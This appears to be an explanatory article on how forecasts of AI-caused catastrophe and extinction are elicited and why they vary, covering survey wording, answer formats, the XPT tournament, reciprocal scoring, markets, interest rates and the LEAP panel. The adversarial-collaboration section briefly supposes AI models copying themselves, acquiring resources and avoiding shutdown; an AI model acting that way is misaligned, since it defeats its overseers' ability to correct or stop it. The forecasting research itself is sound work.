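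The main question used ESPAI's wording about "future AI advances" but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered seven ranges instead of a blank for a number. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range afterward.

The medians make the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and newcomers moved most. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

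| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 20% in the last row represents two people, too few to show that experts in general became less worried. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

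Before a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attendees who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as those who did not. This does not fit the idea that knowledge raises concern, but newcomers who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers. After the talk, the less familiar attendees gave the higher estimates.

Hearing the arguments therefore probably raises the estimates of people who are new to them, at least briefly. But the study had no comparison group, and its audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the polls were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote both the study and the book. A persuasive skeptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates by as much.

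Both explanations could be true, since alarmed people may seek out the arguments and then become more alarmed. But newcomers' estimates moved by 12 points in about an hour, so they are a poor guide to what the same people will think a month later.

### Three versions of the extinction question

The effect of wording is easier to measure than the effect of expertise, because organizers can assign wordings at random, as ESPAI did with its three questions about extinction or disempowerment.

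| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Deliberate misuse is another. For any one person, then:

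p(catastrophe from loss of control) ≤ p(catastrophe from AI advances)

If everyone follows this rule, the median and the mean for the narrow question can't exceed those for the broad one. No individual broke it, because each person saw only one version. But the organizers assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have had nearly the same beliefs, yet their answers are inconsistent with each other.

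The 3.2-point gap between the 2023 groups' means is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.7 times its standard error, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The much smaller 2022 groups differed in the same direction.

When an individual makes this mistake, judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it, psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports experiments in which participants often gave inconsistent probabilities for combinations of everyday events such as rain and wind. The paper attributes such errors to random noise in otherwise sound reasoning. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has defended such answers on the grounds that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events. Extinction is not repeatable, but weather is, so his defense doesn't cover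 the weather errors. For the AI question, the wording is another plausible cause, because "inability to control" suggests how the disaster happens, while "AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine that themselves.

A headline that gives 10% as AI researchers' estimate of the risk of extinction uses the answer to the narrower question. The median answer to the broader question, which is closer to what most people mean by p(doom), was 5%.

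The mean answer was 16.2% without a deadline and 14.4% with a 100-year deadline. A deadline should lower the estimate, and it did, but only slightly. Taken literally, the two means imply that almost 90% of the danger falls within the next century. Respondents may believe that, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

Respondents to ESPAI's question about long-run effects gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9%, even though they were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so a higher figure for the worst left less for the others. Someone asked only about extinction doesn't have to consider how likely the good outcomes are.

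### Asking for dates or for probabilities

Many estimates of AI risk depend on when very capable systems will arrive, and those forecasts are also sensitive to wording. In ESPAI, the forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years when respondents gave probabilities for set periods (the fixed-years format) and 17 years when they gave a number of years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format).

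Someone who expects an even chance within 17 years should give slightly more than 50% for 20 years in the fixed-years format. To compare the groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The fixed-years format produced later dates in earlier rounds too.

The cause is uncertain. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% seems to imply that the machines will come eventually, and people who doubt it must write "never" or invent a distant date. When asked for the chance within 10 years, they can easily give a small number. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

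Anyone who uses such forecasts to calculate p(doom) by a certain date faces the same problem. Counting from 2023, the machines have a 50% chance of existing by about 2040 under one format and by about 2057 under the other. Whether an estimate of catastrophe by 2045 assumes that the machines will probably exist by then could therefore depend on the format.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves. In the 2023 round, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the period grew longer, such as a higher chance of reaching a milestone within 10 years than within 20. The organizers treated these answers as errors and removed them.

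The order of questions may matter as well. Before they forecast when machines could do every job, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who forecast when machines could do every task were not given such a list. Grace and colleagues think working through specific cases might help explain why the forecast for jobs was about 70 years later than the forecast for tasks.

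### Percentages and odds

Small probabilities are also hard to measure in a survey. A chance of 1 in 200 is five thousand times as large as a chance of 1 in a million, but both fall between 0% and 1%, so someone who answers in whole percentages has to round to one or the other. When the true answers are near zero, mistakes tend to raise the average. If 49 people answer 0% and one person misreads the question and answers 50%, the mean is 1%.

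Experts can also find it hard to estimate probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which medical specialists estimated probabilities for patients with cancer of the esophagus. When they had to mark their answers on a line from 0 to 1, the specialists felt uncomfortable because the line gave them little to go by, and they tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. They then tried to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which was very hard and sometimes impossible because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. People who forecast human extinction have no past cases to draw on.

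The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested how much the answer format affects estimates of extinction risk. Alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022, it surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

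In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which was about 600,000 times lower than the earlier estimate for AI.

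The follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples together, so its results don't show which had the greater effect, though the examples clearly had some. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when the institute removed the smallest examples in a later version, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He said they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have meant that the risk was very low.

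The format of the answer probably matters too. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as larger when they read "1 in 20" than when they read "5%". Someone who wants to express a small risk might therefore accept "1%" but find "1 in 100" too alarming and choose a much larger second number.

Percentages can distort answers in the other direction. Karger recalled a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was an optimist about AI. Asked whether that meant a zero chance of extinction, Khan answered (in Karger's paraphrase), "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." A 15% chance sounds low in everyday conversation, but it would be an enormous risk of everyone dying.

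Nobody has published a test of whether AI researchers would change their answers as much as the college graduates did. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guessed that the format mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, were used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the results a great deal.

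*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* argues that its respondents are unlikely to give radically lower numbers after seeing more examples of risks, because those who had thought more about the subject gave higher numbers. The table it cites is hard to believe. It shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But only 38% of all respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, so almost none of those who had thought a moderate amount could have done so. Another table gives a median of 5% for both groups. The medians on the direct extinction questions, 9% for those who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little, support the argument better, but they show only that more thought is correlated with higher answers, not how seeing more examples would change those answers.

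The answer of 1 in 30 million is not a reliable measure of the public's real opinion either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that extremely low estimates deserve suspicion even when scientists have calculated them, because the chance of an error in the calculation may be far larger than the calculated risk. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in 30 million, but has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), or 3,000 times higher. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million about AI has to be almost certain of the reasons for thinking it safe, and few of the college graduates can have had reasons that strong.

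The graduates seem to have had a general feeling that extinction was unlikely, which they expressed as 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other. Karger advises people who use such estimates in their own models to add more uncertainty.

### Designing better questions

Survey designers can partly fix most of these problems. Publishing results by employer or profession, as Bensinger and Field did, shows how much one group raises or lowers the total, but it doesn't correct for people who were never invited. One commenter on Bensinger's survey suggested asking separately for people's independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, which would show how much specialists agree because they defer to one another. A study of persuasion needs a comparison group, like the readers of Field's WIRED article, and a second measurement some weeks later.

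ESPAI gives respondents randomly chosen versions of some questions, which reveals a framing effect but doesn't remove it, and leaves fewer answers per question. The organizers also tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would resolve one of the ambiguities that the summit attendees pointed out.

Averaging the results from the two formats for dates gives the right answer only if their errors cancel. Researchers can test which format works better by using questions whose outcomes can be checked. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people for seven surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions about quantities. Participants gave probabilities for some questions and values for others, and in the fifth survey they answered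 the questions from the first again with the formats reversed. Researchers can then compare the same person's two answers with each other and with the outcome.

For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends frequencies, since percentages would need decimals, and suggests giving the same figure in more than one format. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, as the institute's examples required people to do. Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed separating the effect of the examples from that of the format by giving one group the same rare events in percentages and another group odds with mostly common events, such as a die landing on 5.

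Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. In September 2024 Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment to find which formats produce the most accurate answers to such questions. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better than others.

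Success with bee stings may not carry over to extinction, because records of stings exist. Karger proposes working up to the harder cases through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past deaths are some guide, but forecasters would also have to guess how technology will change the risk.

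## Forecasting tournaments, markets and structured debate

Participants in a forecasting tournament spend weeks or months on precisely defined questions, explain their forecasts to one another, revise them, and compete for prizes for accuracy. By contrast, half the researchers who took the 2023 ESPAI survey finished within 16 minutes, and they earned nothing extra for careful answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, where the first superforecasters earned their reputation.

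### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and Ezra Karger help run the Forecasting Research Institute, which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. They wanted experts and superforecasters to answer the same questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that earlier definitions of AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, so the team spent about six months writing definitions. They set the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors and the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity.

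The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these counts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialized in AI.

About 500 people applied, some after reading *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many people in the effective altruism movement treat extinction risks as a priority, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning they were the ones willing to spend four months on the project.

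The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

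Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as spending on the largest AI training run. They also had to write down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute also set money aside to pay the people whose forecasts about 2024 and 2030 were most accurate, once the answers were known.

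### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Tournament organizers usually pay according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect their best score when they report what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability p, and who reports f, expects a score of:

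p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

This is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to receive a bad score for calling it unlikely. The first term drops out, and the remaining term, (1 − p)f², is smallest when f is zero, whatever the person believes, so a prize for accuracy about extinction would give everyone an incentive to answer 0%.

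People could survive a catastrophe short of extinction and collect their winnings, but a small prize due in 2100 would motivate few people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes supplementing ordinary scores with measures of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. Its main example is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had already tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021).

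In reciprocal scoring, organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer. As soon as the tournament ends, the organizers can pay more to forecasters whose predictions were closer to that median.

This method can reward careful research rather than guesses about guesses. Karger and colleagues give an example with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the lazy answer, nobody gains by doing the work. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always works hard, and that everyone who works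 hard arrives at the same figure, they can win only by doing the modeling themselves.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The truth can be a Schelling point when people have no other obvious way to coordinate.

A simple model shows where the method can go wrong. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. The forecast that suits them best is a weighted average:

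f = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

If the forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, the two quantities in the numerator are the same, and the best strategy is to report an honest forecast. But someone who believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives both aims equal weight will report 5.5%. A larger prize would move the reported forecast closer to 1%.

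Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting only forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect a biased answer. This is reasonable for elections or oil prices, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Private information also causes a problem, since a forecaster who has read an untranslated article has an incentive to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. A large team is less likely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Anonymity makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on an answer in advance.

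Reciprocal scoring rewards accurate forecasts when both groups can find the relevant evidence, look for it, and trust each other to interpret it well. If one group's opinion is already well known, the other group can score just as well with less effort by repeating it.

In June 2021 the team tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three conditions. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's uncertainty, the accuracy group did slightly better than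 the matching group.

The superforecasters did better than all three groups on the main measure, so they were a good group for people to try to match. The experiment can't show whether they would also be a good group to match on questions about extinction.

Agreement between skilled groups also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the summer of 2020, the team asked two panels of about a dozen top forecasters each to predict US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies. The panels ranked the policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual count was nearly 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in 2021 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

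For each long-range question in the XPT, participants gave their own forecast without any reward, then earned money for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The widely quoted XPT figures are the unrewarded forecasts, although Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivized.

### What the forecasters concluded

Participants last changed their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These were the final median forecasts for AI, where "domain experts" means only the AI specialists.

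| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The domain experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups considered a global catastrophe several times more likely than extinction. One reason raised in the discussions was the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people. Millions live in remote places, and an AI system would have little to gain from hunting them down. This argument doesn't apply to disempowerment, which the XPT left out, so the experts' 3% is not directly comparable with the 5% medians from ESPAI.

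Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%. For nuclear war, the specialists' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters'.

The two groups disagreed somewhat about how soon AI would advance, and far more about how it would change the world. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

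After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the domain experts. The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile with each other. If advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and AGI by 2070 means a 1% chance of extinction, the overall risk should be at least 0.5%, more than twice what they gave. Different definitions could explain some of this, since the follow-up question used its own description of AGI and didn't specify the cause of extinction. Medians from different questions also needn't follow the product rule exactly.

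When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk was low.

The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates. In the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and in the top fifth of domain experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. These lower figures deserve extra weight if people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well. But superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, which would help them predict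 each other's answers even if they had no special knowledge of AI.

A more direct test is to compare how skeptics and worriers did on questions with known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a later review by the Forecasting Research Institute, found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

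### Four months of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to bring together people with knowledge and people with forecasting skill so that they would converge on good predictions, and reports that they didn't. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, given privately at the start, was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

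The change was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but Karger does not put much weight on it. The standard test treats forecasts as independent, although the forecasters had been talking to each other for months. The comparison is also harder to interpret because 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much if they had stayed.

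Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mostly blamed the format for how little so much discussion had achieved. They argued in comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject in the meantime. The same person had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions and should have focused on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability.

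Karger followed the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. In one kind of unproductive argument, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest, less flatteringly, that participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. If they had carefully weighed each other's evidence, they should have moved closer together. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The same pattern would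 appear, though, if these participants were right that AI will seem manageable until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a more structured debate, called an adversarial collaboration. In this format, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would bear on the dispute. The group consisted of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. According to a participant's comment on Astral Codex Ten, the skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

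At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. After participants had spent roughly 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The organizers chose people with strong opinions, so the size of the gap is not evidence about opinion in general.

The organizers wanted to distinguish four explanations for such a disagreement: the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the long run, or they had different views of how the world works in general. Karger considers the first refuted, because by the end most participants understood the opposing arguments well and still disagreed. Nothing in the results suggests that more time would have helped, though someone could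 still argue that participants needed 1,000 hours.

To test the second explanation, the organizers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Each crux had to have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would think about AI risk if that answer turned out to be right. The organizers could then calculate how far apart the two groups expected to be once everyone knew the answer.

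The most important crux for the worried group was whether an independent testing body such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the skeptics' estimate would rise as well, from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. Their current estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe in the two cases, so if x is what they would believe without the finding:

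0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

This gives x ≈ 0.09%. The skeptics were 99% sure that waiting for the answer would move them from 0.1% to 0.09%.

Another crux for the worried group was a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year, which might lead governments to invest heavily in military AI. Even the best crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for more informative questions by interviewing AI experts and superforecasters about chains of events that would change their minds.

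The one-point figure averages over what participants expected, and a result before 2030 that skeptics consider very unlikely would still change their estimate a lot. But even after the METR finding, their estimate would be 1%, far below the worried group's starting point.

The evidence fits the two remaining explanations better. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. The groups also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and cases where AI halves the population and greatly reduces human wellbeing. The skeptics gave these a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

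That is surprisingly close for people whose estimates for this century differed more than a hundredfold. Spread evenly over ten centuries, a 30% risk would be about 3.5% per century, far above the skeptics' 0.12% by 2100. The skeptics must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, or have been thinking mostly of disasters short of an existential catastrophe. Because the two questions covered different events, the answers can't show how much each explanation contributed.

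This disagreement rests on another about how fragile the world is. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks societies usually notice dangers and adapt will expect regulation and repairs, while someone who thinks societies often fail to do so will expect AI to advance faster than they can respond. No single test result before 2030 would refute either view. Karger points out that the correlation between the risk estimates could have a simpler cause, since people who expect powerful AI may also expect it to make biological weapons and nuclear war more likely.

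### Why a market cannot price extinction

A prediction market lets people bet on events by trading contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely can expect to profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it is less likely, by selling. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability.

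Buyers can't profit from a contract that pays out on human extinction, because it is worthless if humanity survives and nobody can collect if it doesn't. Even someone certain of extinction therefore has no financial reason to pay one cent for it. Sellers face less risk, but they have to leave a deposit until the deadline. On a contract for 2100, a seller who collects 2 cents has to tie up most of a dollar for more than 70 years, and would earn more from a savings account. The price would probably stay at a few cents whether the true risk was zero or 50%.

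A market on a catastrophe that kills 10% of the population could in principle pay out, but traders would have to trust that the exchange would still be operating and that money would still have value.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses points and reputation instead of money. Volunteers post probabilities, can revise them at any time, and receive scores when the answers are known. The site combines their forecasts into a community estimate that gives more weight to recent ones. For comparison with the XPT, Hadshar listed Metaculus figures of 3.99% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for the closest equivalent to extinction. The second figure is between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3%.

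Points don't solve the problem, because the site can score a forecast of extinction only if people survive. A user who wanted only points would enter the lowest probability allowed. The community's estimate was well above that, so many users were probably ignoring the score and stating what they believed. That makes the estimate similar to a survey of people who like forecasting, although these people have track records on other questions.

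Traders can also bet on something they will live to see. The Manifold market on ESPAI's next results pays out according to how researchers answer the survey. Like reciprocal scoring, it rewards people for predicting opinions, so even a trader who thinks the researchers are badly wrong should bet on what they will say.

Two people can also make a bet in which the pessimist is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation, and Yudkowsky comes out ahead only if the world ends before he has to repay it. Anyone who expected that could borrow a larger sum from a bank and spend it.

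### Reading interest rates

If enough people expected the world to end, their saving and borrowing would affect interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), an essay named after the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect all available information. They looked at long-term real interest rates, the rates on loans and bonds lasting decades minus expected inflation.

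A standard economic model relates the real interest rate r to what people expect:

r ≈ δ + x + γg

Here δ is people's ordinary impatience, x is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. People who expect to die soon, or expect AI to make them rich, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. The expectation of either dangerous or beneficial AI should therefore push rates up. Long-term real rates were low when the essay appeared, so its authors concluded that investors did not expect either kind of transformation within about 30 years.

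The method detects an expected boom much more easily than a moderate chance of extinction. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the interest rate. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, about what Hubinger and Hinton have suggested, is roughly 1% a year and adds only one point. Government borrowing, aging populations and central banks can easily move rates by that much. Even a large rise in rates could not be read as a p(doom), because investors might have become more hopeful about growth.

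The main objection is that low interest rates show what investors expect only if investors have thought about the question and can profit from being right. Someone who foresees extinction can bet on higher rates by shorting long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If they never do, the trader loses money every year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that markets could be mistaken, and suggest that readers who are sure they are mistaken should place that bet.

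Fear of AI could also lower interest rates, because people who expect to lose their jobs to it but survive have a good reason to save more.

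## Repeated expert panels and forecasts made by AI models

Central banks also use interest rates to infer how much inflation people expect. Because other things move those rates too, central banks survey people directly and repeatedly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,300 households every month, and a household can stay in the survey for up to a year. Households often guess too high, but their answers are still useful because the bank can see when the same people change their minds, for example by expecting 3% inflation in spring and 5% in autumn.

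One-off surveys of AI researchers can't show whether individual researchers have changed their minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022. The fall could reflect a change in researchers' views or a change in who replied. A panel survey can distinguish between the two because it questions the same people repeatedly.

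### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. In the first three surveys, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

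Each wave has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute pays extra for accurate forecasts once the answers are known. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Panelists also explain each forecast in writing. Human and AI judges grade these rationales, and the best win prizes. The institute keeps the grading criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. The researchers use the rationales, which totaled 1.7 million words in the first three waves, to find out why forecasts differ.

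Recruitment was harder than for ESPAI. The team listed about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one of the first three waves. Another 59 experts took part, most of them probably through recommendations, which the team also accepted. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts on the original list but 28% of those who responded, so the team gives this group's answers less weight. Adjusting for this alone would halve the weight of each of their answers (14/28) and multiply the weight of everyone else's by about 1.2 (86/72), but the team also adjusts for age, education, employer and other traits at the same time. Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting hardly changed their main results, though it can't correct for unmeasured differences in opinion.

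Panels also lose members. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. Researchers can deal with this by comparing only the people who answered both times, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In summer 2025 and again the following spring, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

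### The catastrophe forecasts of 2026

In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They also gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' answers for both scenarios, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall figures for experts and superforecasters.

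| Median forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
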